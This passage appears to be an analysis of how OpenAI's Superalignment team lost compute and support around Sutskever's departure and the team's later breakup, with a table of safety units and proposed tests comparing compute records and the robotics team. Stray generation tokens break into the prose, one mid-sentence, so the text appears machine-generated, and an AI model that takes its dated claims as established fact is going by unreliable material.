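| Unit stayed separate | Superalignment, July to November 2023 | Superalignment, November 2023 to spring 2024; Anthropic's safeguards research team, from February 2026 |
| Unit broken up | Mission Alignment, early 2026 | Superalignment, from May 2024; AGI Readiness, from October 2024 |

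The most informative period is the winter of 2023 to 2024, when Sutskever had stopped working but the Superalignment team was still separate. Kahn's sources said the team had worse access to compute in those months. This suggests that losing a sponsor can hurt a team before anyone changes its structure, though the board's defeat may have contributed.

Compute records could help show whether lost support or the change of structure did more harm, if OpenAI tracked compute by project instead of by team, because a project can still be tracked after its researchers change teams. If the number of chips for the team's experiments fell sharply after November 2023 and then held steady after the merger, lost support did most of the harm. If it stayed steady over the winter and fell only after the researchers had joined other teams, the change of structure is the better explanation. The test would also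 need records of researchers' working time.

The robotics team is another comparison, because OpenAI absorbed it in much the same way but without the same disputes over safety. If robotics experiments keep their chips and staff for a year after the merger, integration alone can't explain why speculative safety experiments lost theirs. If robotics experiments lose about as much as the safety experiments did, the cause is probably the way OpenAI absorbs separate teams.
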